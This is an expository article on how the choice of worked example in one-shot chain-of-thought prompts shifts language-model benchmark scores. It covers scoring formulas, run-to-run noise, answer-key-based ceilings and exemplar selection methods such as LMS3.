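# How the choice of worked example in one-shot chain-of-thought prompts changes language models' benchmark scores

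## The parts of a one-shot chain-of-thought prompt and how its score is computed

A one-shot chain-of-thought prompt shows a language model one solved problem, with the working written out, and then asks it a new problem, called the test question. Researchers use such prompts to test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The solved problem, called the exemplar, consists of a question, the solution steps (the rationale) and a final answer. A prompt with several exemplars is called few-shot, and a prompt with none is called zero-shot.

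Whoever runs the test picks the exemplar, usually from outside the set of test questions, and the choice affects the score. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models 279 competition problems, each lightly rewritten from an older problem and still solvable by the same method. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.37% of them with a random exemplar from the same branch of mathematics and 83.15% with the corresponding older problem as the exemplar. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 63.08% to 77.06%, so it scored higher than Claude with the random exemplar but lower with the older problem. OpenAI's o1-mini rose only slightly, from 92.83% to 94.98%.

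That swap gives the model a lot of help, since the older problem nearly gives away the method and each test question gets its own exemplar. A much smaller edit can also change the score. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept one exemplar for a whole test and added a single irrelevant sentence, about someone's peaches, to its question. On 4,000 arithmetic questions that contained similar distractions, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 rose from 72.4% to 76.8%. On ordinary questions, the same edit lowered the score by one percentage point (a "point" from here on).

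The exemplar effect is the change in a model's score when one exemplar replaces another and everything else stays fixed. The model-by-exemplar interaction is the difference in this effect between models, which can change their ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 21 points from the swap and GPT-4o about 14, so the interaction is about 7 points.

### The Elsa prompt

Shi and colleagues edited an exemplar from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022). Zhou and colleagues wrote it for a plain chain-of-thought prompt to compare with their own technique, in which the model first splits a problem into smaller ones. The right-hand column shows the prompt from top to bottom.

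| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction (optional) | Solve grade school math problems. |
| Exemplar question: the facts | Elsa has 5 apples. Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa. |
| Exemplar question: what it asks | How many apples do they have together? |
| Rationale: a fact restated | Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa, |
| Rationale: first sum | so Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples. |
| Rationale: second sum | Elsa and Anna have 5 + 7 = 12 apples together. |
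| Answer sentence | The answer is 12. |
| Test question | (a problem from the benchmark) |

In the prompt, the letter Q comes before each question and the letter A before each solution. The prompt ends after a final A, and the model continues from there.

Zhou and colleagues used no instruction. The instruction in the table comes from Shi and colleagues, who followed it with a second sentence permitting the model to ignore irrelevant information. The first sentence alone made no significant difference to their scores, but the second helped. Zhou and colleagues print the exemplar in two versions. The one in the body of the paper has a colon before the 12 in the answer sentence, and the one in the appendix, which lists the prompts for the experiments, does not.

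### From prompt to score

The exemplar changes the text that the model continues, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Each test question therefore starts from the same model. A language model produces its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, including the exemplar about Elsa's apples. In-context learning is improvement on a task that comes from examples in the prompt, without any training.

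A decoding method then uses the probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Shi and colleagues decoded greedily for most of their runs. For the rest, they sampled 20 solutions per question at temperature 0.7 and took the majority answer.

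One of their test questions concerns Maria, who buys soap at $8.00 a bar. Each bar lasts two months, and she wants to stock up for a year. After the Elsa exemplar, the model wrote that a year has 12 months, computed 8.00 × 12 / 2 and ended with "The answer is $48.00.", a sentence form copied from the exemplar. The scoring program then uses a rule, called answer extraction, to find the final answer in the model's text. A simple rule takes what follows "The answer is" and strips the dollar sign and the trailing zeros. That leaves 48, which matches the stored answer, so the question gets a mark of 1. Shi and colleagues also asked the question with an extra sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. This time the model multiplied 8 by 12, left out the two-month life of the bar and answered $96.00, which got a mark of 0.

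The benchmark score is the average of these marks. Write *m* for the model, *e* for the exemplar, *Q* for the set of test questions, *m*(*e*, *q*) for the text that the model generates when it reads exemplar *e* and then question *q*, *x* for the extraction rule and *a*(*q*) for the stored answer. Then

accuracy(*m*, *e*, *Q*) = (1 / |*Q*|) × Σ 1[ *x*(*m*(*e*, *q*)) = *a*(*q*) ]

where the sum runs over every *q* in *Q*, |*Q*| is the number of questions, and the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Under sampling, the accuracy is itself a random quantity, and an evaluator has to average it over repeated runs. Shi and colleagues define accuracy in almost the same way, except that their formula has a single symbol for the "method", which covers the model and its prompt together. Published tables often do likewise when they print one number beside a model's name. With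 *e* written out, the exemplar effect is just accuracy(*m*, *e*′, *Q*) − accuracy(*m*, *e*, *Q*).

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, tested eight exemplars one at a time on every question of a grade-school arithmetic benchmark, using code-davinci-002. At least six of the eight exemplars led to a correct answer on 40.0% of the questions, and at most one did on 28.3%. On the remaining 31.7%, between two and five exemplars led to a correct answer, so the score on those questions depended heavily on which exemplar was in the prompt.

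The extraction rule is rarely as simple as the one for Maria's soap. Answers in harder mathematics may be fractions or formulas, which can be written in several equivalent ways. Huang and colleagues therefore standardized the text of each answer, then used an algebra program to check whether the two expressions were equal. Other evaluators have a second language model, a "judge", make the comparison, and the exemplar can then affect the score through the judge. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested a model on questions about videos with five different single exemplars and recorded accuracies from 53.06% to 71.20%. Their judge's prompt also included the exemplar, with a sample verdict. On a subset of 200 questions, the model's answers were byte-identical under every prompt they tried, yet the judge's verdicts still changed. Some of the 18-point spread therefore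 comes from lenient marking. In the notation above, *x* depended on *e*, and an evaluator who wants to study the model has to keep *x* independent of *e*.

### Three kinds of model

A base model has learned only to continue text. After a question, a solution and another question, the most likely continuation is another solution in the same style, so the exemplar supplies both the task and the layout of the answer. Without an exemplar, a base model may do badly for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Yandex's technical report on its base model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), notes that base models often make formatting errors in this setting. One competitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, scored close to zero in every zero-shot setting that Yandex tried on hard reasoning problems, but reached 80.7% on an easier mathematics benchmark with five exemplars in the prompt. The difference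 in difficulty explains some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have had further training to follow requests, and asking them to solve a problem step by step is usually enough. Huang and colleagues therefore used zero-shot prompts by default and added worked examples in a side experiment.

A reasoning model, such as o1-mini or DeepSeek's R1, is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed. It does this whether or not the prompt shows it how. Still, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that several R1 models did best on a hard competition set when the prompt contained exactly one exemplar.

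### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks supply much of the evidence on exemplars in mathematics.

- GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems like Maria's, with 1,319 test questions.
- MATH consists of problems from American high-school competitions in seven subjects, graded from level 1 to level 5; MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of them.
- MGSM is a set of 250 GSM8K problems that human translators put into ten other languages.
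- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly high-school competition whose problems serve as a test for the stronger models.

A benchmark's size matters as much as its difficulty when comparing two exemplars' scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that a single answer changes a score on the 30-question AIME 2024 set by about 3 points, but on GSM8K the change is less than a tenth of a point. The paper also ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used for sampling, and found that scores on the AIME set varied by up to 15%. A 5-point difference between two exemplars on AIME, measured with one run each, could easily be due to chance.

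Scores on these sets are also computed in different ways. Yandex reports a zero-shot score of 96.7% for its base model on AIME 2026, but that score is pass@32, which counts a problem as solved if any of 32 sampled attempts is correct. The accuracy defined above allows only one attempt per problem.

### From eight exemplars to one

Before chain-of-thought prompting, few-shot prompts paired each question with only its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the reasoning steps between question and answer. They wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. On GSM8K, the added steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. The team also tested whether the choice of exemplars mattered. Two co-authors wrote their own rationales for the same eight problems,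 and the team drew three other sets of eight from GSM8K's training questions. Scores varied from set to set, but every set beat the answer-only prompts by a wide margin.

Using one exemplar instead of eight saves money, because providers charge by the token and every test question has to include all the exemplars. With eight, a full pass over GSM8K sends the model 10,552 solved problems along with the 1,319 it is supposed to solve. Chen and colleagues found that a single random exemplar lowered accuracy by 0 to 7% compared with the full seven or eight. However, they drew a new exemplar for each question, so their figure averages over the pool and doesn't show how any one exemplar would do. A shorter prompt also helped in 2022 because many models accepted only about 2,000 tokens of input. That limit has mostly gone, though space still runs short in tests built on very long documents. Zhou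 and colleagues also wanted simplicity. They liked that the Elsa exemplar contained nothing specific to the benchmark, and it scored within about 0.3 points of the eight-exemplar prompt.

A one-shot prompt also makes the effect of the exemplar easier to isolate, because there is no order to choose. Eight exemplars can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and the order can matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues cite a case in which reordering alone raised GPT-3's score from 54.3% to 93.4% on a test of judging whether film reviews are favourable, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, describes swings of similar size. The problem is not universal, since Wei and colleagues found their own arithmetic prompts fairly robust to order.

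A one-shot prompt also avoids interference between exemplars, because it contains only one. Chen and colleagues took GSM8K questions that the model answered correctly with one particular exemplar, added a second exemplar that also worked when used alone, and saw accuracy fall. Part of that fall is due to the selection, since accuracy could not rise on questions the model already answered correctly. Still, the result means that two exemplars that each work alone can fail together. *Lost in the Logic* (2024), which did not select questions this way, tested GPT-3.5 on 43 logic-game questions from the US law school admission test. One exemplar gave 28.8%, another gave 25.1%, and the two together gave 23.3%. The differences amount to two or three questions, so they prove little by themselves. But a few-shot experiment that replaces one of several exemplars measures the new exemplar's own effect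 combined with its effect on the others, while a one-shot experiment measures the exemplar alone.

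## Measuring how far the score moves when the example is swapped

To measure the exemplar effect for one model, an evaluator collects a pool of exemplars and runs the whole benchmark once with each as the only worked example in the prompt. The decoding method and the extraction rule stay the same throughout. The evaluator then enters the marks in a table with one row per exemplar and one column per question. Adding a row for a zero-shot run shows whether an exemplar helps at all.

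Here is an invented table with four exemplars and ten questions.

| Exemplar | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | mean 60% |

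The scores run from 50% to 70%, a range of 20 points, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Adding an exemplar to the pool can widen the range but never narrow it, so the standard deviation is better for comparing pools of different sizes.

The model gets Q1 to Q4 right and Q10 wrong with every exemplar, so all the variation in score comes from Q5 to Q9. It gets the same score with exemplars B and C, but its results differ on four questions, so an evaluator who kept only the scores would think the two exemplars were equivalent.

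Tang and Dong (2024) used a record like this in *Demonstration Notebook* to match exemplars to questions. They learned only from questions that the model answered correctly with some exemplars and not with others, because the other questions don't show which exemplar to use. They also dropped any exemplar if the model solved all the same questions with another one. That rule would remove D, because the model also solves every one of D's questions with A.

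The spread between exemplars can't be worked out from the column totals alone. The totals in this table would be the same whether all four exemplars scored 60% or they scored 90%, 60%, 50% and 40%. An evaluator therefore needs to publish the row scores too. The best-known experiment of this kind did not include them.

### Eight exemplars on GSM8K

Chen and colleagues ran code-davinci-002 with each of Wei and colleagues' eight exemplars. They call an exemplar "positive" for a question if the model answers correctly when prompted with that exemplar alone, and "negative" if it doesn't. The same exemplar can be positive for one question and negative for another. All eight were positive for a question about Alisa's bike ride and negative for one about a beanstalk that Mark plants.

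From the column totals, they estimated the accuracy with one random exemplar. If *N* is the number of exemplars and *p*ₙ is the share of questions with exactly *n* positive exemplars, then

expected accuracy = Σ *p*ₙ × *n* / *N*

where the sum runs from *n* = 1 to *N*. For the invented table this gives 0.4 × 4/4 + 0.1 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 2/4 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.6, which is the mean of the four scores. It has to be, because the formula adds up the same marks by column instead of by row.

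The formula gives 52% for GSM8K and 71% for CSQA, a set of commonsense questions. Chen and colleagues note that both figures match the accuracy they measured when they drew a random exemplar for each question. This match is nearly automatic, because drawing an exemplar for each question amounts to picking one mark at random from each column, and with 1,319 questions the resulting accuracy has a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points.

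With all eight exemplars in the prompt, the model scored about 60% on GSM8K, 8 points above its 52% with one exemplar. That gap is slightly larger than the 0 to 7% loss the paper reports for a single random exemplar, but both scores are rounded, so the real gap may be 7. Even so, GSM8K is at the top of the reported range, and the paper understates the loss by calling it "slight", since the model loses a net one in seven or eight of its correct answers.

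The exemplar can matter far more on some benchmarks than on others. Chen and colleagues count a question as easy if at least six of the eight exemplars are positive for it, and as hard if at most one is. The last column below covers the questions in between and is calculated by subtraction.

| Benchmark | Easy | Hard | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.0% | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| CSQA | 58.0% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
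| SVAMP | 62.6% | 14.3% | 23.1% |
| AQuA | 28.3% | 55.1% | 16.6% |
| AddSub | 82.5% | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| SingleEq | 89.0% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| MultiArith | 94.3% | 0.0% | 5.7% |

All of these except CSQA are sets of arithmetic or algebra problems. The figures for CSQA and AQuA are less certain than the rest because the paper's text gives the hard share of CSQA as 8% and lists only four exemplars for AQuA, which would make a cutoff of six impossible.

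On MultiArith, code-davinci-002 got nearly every question right with any exemplar, so swapping the exemplar could hardly change the score. Current models also get nearly every GSM8K question right, so finding no exemplar effect there mostly shows that the questions are too easy for them.

### The 83% figure

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K was about 83% with one positive exemplar per question. That is 23 points higher than with all eight exemplars, even though the eight include the positive one. They conclude that language models are poor at finding the useful exemplar in a longer prompt.

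But an exemplar is positive only if the model has already answered that question correctly with it. Choosing a positive exemplar therefore means looking at the marks first, and the 83% is simply the share of questions that the model got right at least once in eight attempts. The same procedure gives 90% in the invented table, where no exemplar scores above 70%. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, writes out this kind of ceiling as a formula. In the notation used here, with *c*(*e*, *q*) for the mark on question *q* with exemplar *e*, it is

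ceiling = (1 / |*Q*|) × Σ maxₑ *c*(*e*, *q*)

*FinExam-10K* calls the quantity "nondeployable" because nobody can compute the maximum without the answer key. The quantity also gives a lot of weight to rare successes. On GSM8K, 83% of questions have at least one positive exemplar, so 17% have none. Since 28.3% have at most one, about 11% have exactly one. Each of these questions counts as a full success in the 83% but as only one eighth of a success in the 52%.

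Retrying a single prompt can produce a gap of similar size. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 500 multiple-choice questions without changing the prompt. Counting a question as solved if any of the 32 answers was right, instead of taking the majority answer, raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 22.4 points and that of Qwen3-4B by 10.8. These conditions favoured a large gap, since 32 attempts at temperature 1.0 give a model many chances to guess correctly among a few options. Chen and colleagues' paper lacks a fair control, such as sampling eight solutions with one exemplar and counting any success.

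Some evidence supports them. When they reran the easy questions with a single positive exemplar, the model got nearly 99% right. By definition it should have been 100%, but the result still shows that most of these successes came from the prompt and weren't one-off luck. That doesn't mean the exemplar taught the model anything useful for the question. Under greedy decoding, a small change of wording can happen to produce a correct answer, and the same prompt will then produce it every time. To show that an exemplar suits a question, an evaluator has to choose it without using the model's result on that question, and then run the test.

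*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) estimates how much scores rise in a related case, where the correct answers are used to choose how many solutions to sample for each question before taking a majority vote. Choosing the best number for each question beat a single sample by 14 points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. About 4 to 5 of those points came from using the same samples both to choose the number and to score it.

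In *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, Cui and Sachan (2025) picked the exemplars that made the true answer to each GSM8K question most probable. With these exemplars, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was competitive with 70-billion-parameter models. Choosing exemplars by their similarity to the question, which doesn't require the answer, did worse by around 20% on average over GSM8K and a second dataset. They interpret the difference as untapped potential, but some of it must come from knowing the answer, and their experiment doesn't measure how much.

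### One exemplar against none

An evaluator can use the best exemplar for a whole benchmark, unlike the best exemplar for each question. But its score is also too optimistic if the evaluator picked it using the same results, because the top exemplar's lead is usually partly luck. The mean score over the pool is a better estimate of how an arbitrary exemplar will score.

On one of Ahmad and colleagues' video benchmarks, the best of five exemplars beat the zero-shot prompt by 16.09 points, but the mean of the five was only 5.88 points ahead, and one exemplar fell below zero-shot. The five scores had a standard deviation of 6.81 points, so the standard error of their mean is 6.81 / √5 ≈ 3.05. The mean gain is therefore 1.93 standard errors, and with only five exemplars it would have to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A team that happened to draw the best exemplar would have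 reported a large gain from one-shot prompting, even though the five together don't establish one. These exemplars had no chain of thought, and a lenient judge inflated some of the scores, but the same calculation applies to any pool of exemplars.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They tested eight models from four families (Pythia, OPT, GPT-Neo and Llama 2), with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The eight datasets pose questions such as whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favourable, and ask for short answers with no written reasoning. For each model and dataset, they drew 20 exemplars at random, put them in 20 random orders and measured accuracy after adding each exemplar in turn, usually on 256 questions. The first measurement in each order is a one-shot score.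 They ran the whole procedure five times, which gave 100 one-shot scores per model and dataset. Some exemplars came first more than once, so the 100 scores cover roughly 64 different exemplars.

In nearly every combination of model and dataset, some examples raised accuracy well above the zero-shot score and others lowered it well below. This contradicts earlier advice that one example beats none even if its label is random. Schoch and Ji present the scores in scatter plots without a table, so the exact spread is hard to determine.

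They also used the measurements to select exemplars for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one dataset, taking the six with the best average accuracy and the six with the worst. The best six stayed above the zero-shot score, but randomly chosen exemplars did better once the prompt held more than one exemplar. The worst six never fell below the zero-shot score.

Some of the spread in tasks like these probably comes from the example's label. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave five small instruction-tuned models one example of a sentence pair and varied its label. The label made a significant difference for most of the models, and examples in which one sentence follows from the other worked best. Word problems with numerical answers have no small set of labels for a model to favour, so Schoch and Ji's results may not carry over to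 chain-of-thought prompts in mathematics.

### Separating the exemplar effect from noise

*Lost in the Logic* did use worked solutions. It tested GPT-3.5 on 43 of its 413 logic-game questions with five different exemplars, one per prompt, and the scores were 24.7%, 25.1%, 26.5%, 27.0% and 28.8%. The mean is 26.4% and the range is 4.1 points. All five scores beat the zero-shot score of 23.3%, though guessing among the five options would give 20%. The study asked every question five times, with the correct answer under a different letter each time, so the best exemplar led to nine more correct answers out of 215 than the worst.

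Nine marks are too few to tell the exemplars apart. Only the questions on which two exemplars give different marks affect the difference between their scores. If there are *d* such questions out of *n*, the standard error of the difference is about √*d* / *n*, and the scores need to be about two standard errors apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (Comparing two models takes a similar calculation, which a later section sets out.)

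Suppose swapping the exemplar changes the mark on a fifth of the questions. On GSM8K that is 264 questions, and the score difference has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a difference of 2.5 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. On 43 questions the standard error is nearly 7 points, and the difference would have to exceed 13. Treating all 215 marks, from five versions of each question, as independent lowers the threshold to about 6 points. That is too lenient because marks on versions of the same question are not independent, but the observed difference of 4.1 points is below even this threshold.

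The study's appendix happens to list four of its five-exemplar prompts twice, with the same exemplars in the same order, which shows how much scores vary between runs of the same prompt. The repeated scores differ by 0.5, 2.8, 3.3 and 3.7 points, implying a standard deviation of about 2.0 points for a single run. The five one-shot scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so rerunning one prompt five times could have produced a spread at least as wide. This comparison is rough because scores may vary more between runs with longer prompts than with one-shot prompts.

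The study ran these prompts at temperature 0, but that doesn't remove the noise. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. One possible cause is that providers group many users' requests into batches, which can slightly alter the computation. Under sampling, the seed can change which model scores higher. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran models with 16 different seeds and found that, with some seeds, a small model could match or beat a larger one on certain benchmarks.

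The remedy is to run each exemplar several times. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of how well models link related software requirements, drew five random sets of examples and ran each set five times. Some sets did much better than the zero-shot prompt and others did worse. With repeated runs, an evaluator can subtract the noise from the spread:

variance due to exemplars ≈ variance of the exemplars' mean scores − (variance between runs / *R*)

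where *R* is the number of runs per exemplar. For the logic games *R* is 1, and the estimate is 1.6² − 2.0², or about −1.4. A variance can't be negative, so the best estimate is zero. That doesn't prove that the five exemplars were equally good, only that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Five runs per exemplar would have cut the noise term to a fifth.

### Newer models

The scores of larger and newer models seem to change less when the worked examples are altered. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models eight worked examples of logic puzzles, then added irrelevant facts to the examples' questions and shuffled the premises, keeping the worked solutions and answers correct. On the hardest puzzles, editing all eight examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over five runs from 57.8% to 51.9%, but Qwen3.5-27B's only from 87.1%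 to 86.6%.

High accuracy doesn't explain all of that stability. Qwen2.5-14B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B started close together, at 74.5% and 71.5%, but the older model lost 6.9 points and the newer one lost 1.8. The pattern has exceptions, such as Gemma-4-4B, also a 2026 model, which lost almost nothing on the hardest puzzles but 4.3 points on the medium ones. Qiu and colleagues edited eight exemplars rather than swapping one, so their results are only indirect evidence about one-shot prompts.

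Base models from 2026 can still be sensitive to the choice of worked examples. Yandex reports that this choice substantially changed the reasoning scores of its own base models and of other developers' open ones. For its published comparisons on standard reasoning benchmarks, it picked examples that gave strong results across several models. This is fairer than picking the examples that best suit its own model, but it means the published scores are probably higher than each model's average over a pool of ordinary examples.

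## Choosing the problem that the example solves

Yandex chose its worked examples by the scores several models got with them. More often, evaluators use one fixed problem for the whole benchmark, draw problems at random, or retrieve the solved problem most similar to each test question. Scores obtained by these methods measure different things.

If the worked example is fixed, every model gets the same text and anyone can repeat the test. But the score measures only how the model does with that example. The example may suit the benchmark unusually well or badly, and a single score isn't enough to tell which.

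Drawing one exemplar at random for the whole benchmark has the same drawback, although nobody chose the exemplar to raise a model's score. Drawing a new one for each question gives roughly the mean score over the pool, which hides how much the score varies from one exemplar to another.

Retrieval usually uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then picks the solved problem whose vector is closest to the test question's. Older methods, such as TF-IDF and BM25, compare the words that two texts share and give rare words more weight. With either method, the exemplar *e* in the accuracy formula changes from question to question, so the score depends on the pool and the retrieval rule as well as the model. Adding problems to the pool can raise the score without any change to the model,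 especially if the new problems are near copies of test questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21-point gain in the test by Huang and colleagues came from exemplars of that kind. A score with retrieved exemplars is therefore comparable only with scores that used the same pool and rule.

### A condition for one exemplar to beat none

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to derive mathematically when an exemplar helps. They start from attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. Let *h* be the vector that represents the exemplar, *t* the vector for the test question and *d* the length of these vectors. *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are matrices set during training. Real attention includes a function called softmax, which turns the matches between vectors into positive weights that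 sum to 1. Liu and colleagues remove the softmax, which makes attention linear in those matches. The output for the test question is then a sum of two terms:

*F*(*t*) ≈ (1/√*d*) *W*ᵥ*t* (*W*ₖ*t*)ᵀ *t* + (1/√*d*) *W*ᵥ*h* (*W*ₖ*h*)ᵀ *t*

The first term doesn't contain the exemplar, so it represents the zero-shot output. It equals *W*₀*t*, where *W*₀ = (1/√*d*) *W*ᵥ*t* (*W*ₖ*t*)ᵀ.

The second term resembles the effect of training a linear function on a single data point *z*. Such training changes the function's matrix by the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the error grows fastest) multiplied by *z*ᵀ. If *z* is *W*ₖ*h* and the gradient is *W*ᵥ*h*/√*d*, this change produces exactly the second term. The exemplar therefore acts like one extra training point, even though the model's weights stay fixed.

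The next step is to find out whether this extra point lowers the loss on the test question. Liu and colleagues use influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how the result of training would change if one data point counted slightly more. With *N* for the number of examples in the model's original training data, the estimate is

change in test loss ≈ −(1/*N*) × *g*ₜᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_z

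Here *g*ₜ and *g*_z are the gradients of the loss on the test question and on the exemplar, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The loss falls if the product is positive, or roughly, if a training step that improves the model on the exemplar also improves it on the test question.

Computing the product for a real model would be very expensive, so the proof finds a lower bound for it. The bound is positive, and the exemplar therefore helps, if

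(*λ*_min / *λ*_max) × ‖*g*ₜ‖ > ‖*t* − *z*‖ × (‖*W*ᵥ*h*‖/√*d* + *μC*)

The *λ*s are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of *H*⁻¹, *μ* limits how quickly the gradient can change, and *C* does not depend on the exemplar.

Two properties of the exemplar make the right-hand side small: a short distance ‖*t* − *z*‖ from the test question in the model's own representation, and what Liu and colleagues call inference stability, a small value of ‖*W*ᵥ*h*‖/√*d*. They treat this second quantity as the gradient on the exemplar, so a small value should mean that the model already predicts the exemplar's solution well. The left-hand side depends on the test question and shrinks towards zero if the model already handles that question well, so the condition is hardest to meet on easy questions.

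The proof relies on several approximations. It models a single attention layer without softmax, while real models stack dozens of layers with softmax. It also treats *W*₀ as the weights that minimize the loss over the original training data. Those weights are the same for every question, but *W*₀ contains *t* and so changes with each one. The influence estimate is accurate only for tiny changes, so the proof gives the exemplar the weight of one training example among *N*. A change that small could hardly alter an answer, yet real exemplars alter many. The theorem therefore predicts, at best, the direction of the effect but not its size. A lower loss on the reference solution also doesn't guarantee a correct final answer.

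The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. If the inequality holds, the exemplar helps (granting the approximations), but if it fails, the exemplar may help or hurt. Many useful exemplars would probably fail the test, because in large networks the smallest eigenvalue tends to be a tiny fraction of the largest, which pushes the left-hand side towards zero. Liu and colleagues don't check the inequality on real prompts, because *μ* and *C* are unknown and the gradient takes a lot of computation.

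Instead, they use the theorem to motivate a selection method, LMS3. For each test question, LMS3 multiplies the distance ‖*t* − *z*‖ by the stability term and finds the exemplar with the lowest product. (One passage in the paper has "highest" score, but the derivation requires the lowest.) If that exemplar isn't also among the closest few percent of the pool, LMS3 rejects it and prompts the model zero-shot.

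### The one-shot results

Liu and colleagues compared LMS3 with ten other ways of choosing an exemplar. The table shows percent accuracy for some of these methods, with error ranges where the paper gives them. The "best on validation" row shows results for a fixed exemplar, the one that scored highest on a separate set of questions.

| Exemplar | Llama3-8B, GSM8K | Llama3-8B, MATH | GPT-4, GSM8K | GPT-4, MATH |
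|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 82.0 ± 1.6 | 32.4 ± 2.2 | 95.4 | 75.8 |
| Random | 81.3 ± 0.3 | 33.0 ± 0.9 | 94.6 | 70.2 |
| Best on validation | 81.7 ± 0.8 | 33.2 ± 0.8 | 95.1 | 71.5 |
| Most similar (OpenAI embeddings) | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 34.6 ± 0.2 | 94.5 | 69.9 |
| LMS3 | 83.7 ± 1.1 | 35.3 ± 0.2 | 96.1 | 75.2 |

For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, the differences are small compared with the error ranges. A random exemplar lowered the score by 0.7 points and LMS3 raised it by 1.7, but the ranges for zero-shot and LMS3 overlap. Results for the older Llama2-13B support the method more clearly, as its GSM8K score rose from 41.4 ± 0.4 to 44.7 ± 1.4.

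The LMS3 row isn't purely one-shot, because the method's rejection rule leaves out the exemplar for some questions. When Liu and colleagues switched off this rule, accuracy sometimes fell below zero-shot. Part of the method's advantage therefore comes from selectively omitting the exemplar, which an evaluator who wants a one-shot score can't do.

The exemplar that scored best on the validation set barely beat a random one for Llama3-8B, and for GPT-4 on MATH it gained only 1.3 points. One would expect such small gains if much of its lead on the validation set came from luck.

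GPT-4 lost 5.6 points on MATH with a random exemplar, and it scored below its zero-shot result with every selection method that Liu and colleagues tried on it. ChatGPT rose from 48.2% to 50.3%, so the exemplar's effect differed by 7.7 points between the two models. (Liu and colleagues write in the introduction that ChatGPT was the model that declined on MATH, which contradicts their table.) They suggest that GPT-4 no longer needs chain-of-thought examples, which would explain why it didn't gain from them but not why it lost nearly six points.

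The averages also hide many changes in which problems a model solves. Llama3-8B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed with an exemplar on 1.83% to 34.96% of the problems they had solved zero-shot, depending on the model and benchmark. For example, if a model solves 32% of MATH both with and without an exemplar, but fails with the exemplar on 35% of the problems it had solved zero-shot, it has lost about 11 points and gained as many on other problems. Some of these losses come from noise between runs, which a second zero-shot run would measure.

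The results also provide a rough test of whether an exemplar should be easy for the model, and they suggest that familiarity alone is not enough. SPELL, one of the rival methods, selects exemplars by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. It came second on GSM8K with Llama3-8B but was the worst method on all three benchmarks with Llama2-13B.

### Similar wording and similar solutions

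Choosing an exemplar by similarity did little better than choosing one at random. Five of the methods retrieve the exemplar that most resembles the test question. With Llama3-8B, they averaged 80.7% on GSM8K and 33.9% on MATH, both within a percentage point of the scores with a random exemplar.

One of Liu and colleagues' cases shows how a similar exemplar can fail. The question was to find the sum of the slope and the *y*-intercept of the line through (7, 8) and (9, 0), which is −4 + 36 = 32. The model answered 24 when the exemplar was about finding the sum of a midpoint's coordinates. That exemplar shares much of the question's wording, but finding a midpoint involves neither a slope nor an intercept. The model answered 32 when the exemplar was about the slope of a perpendicular line.

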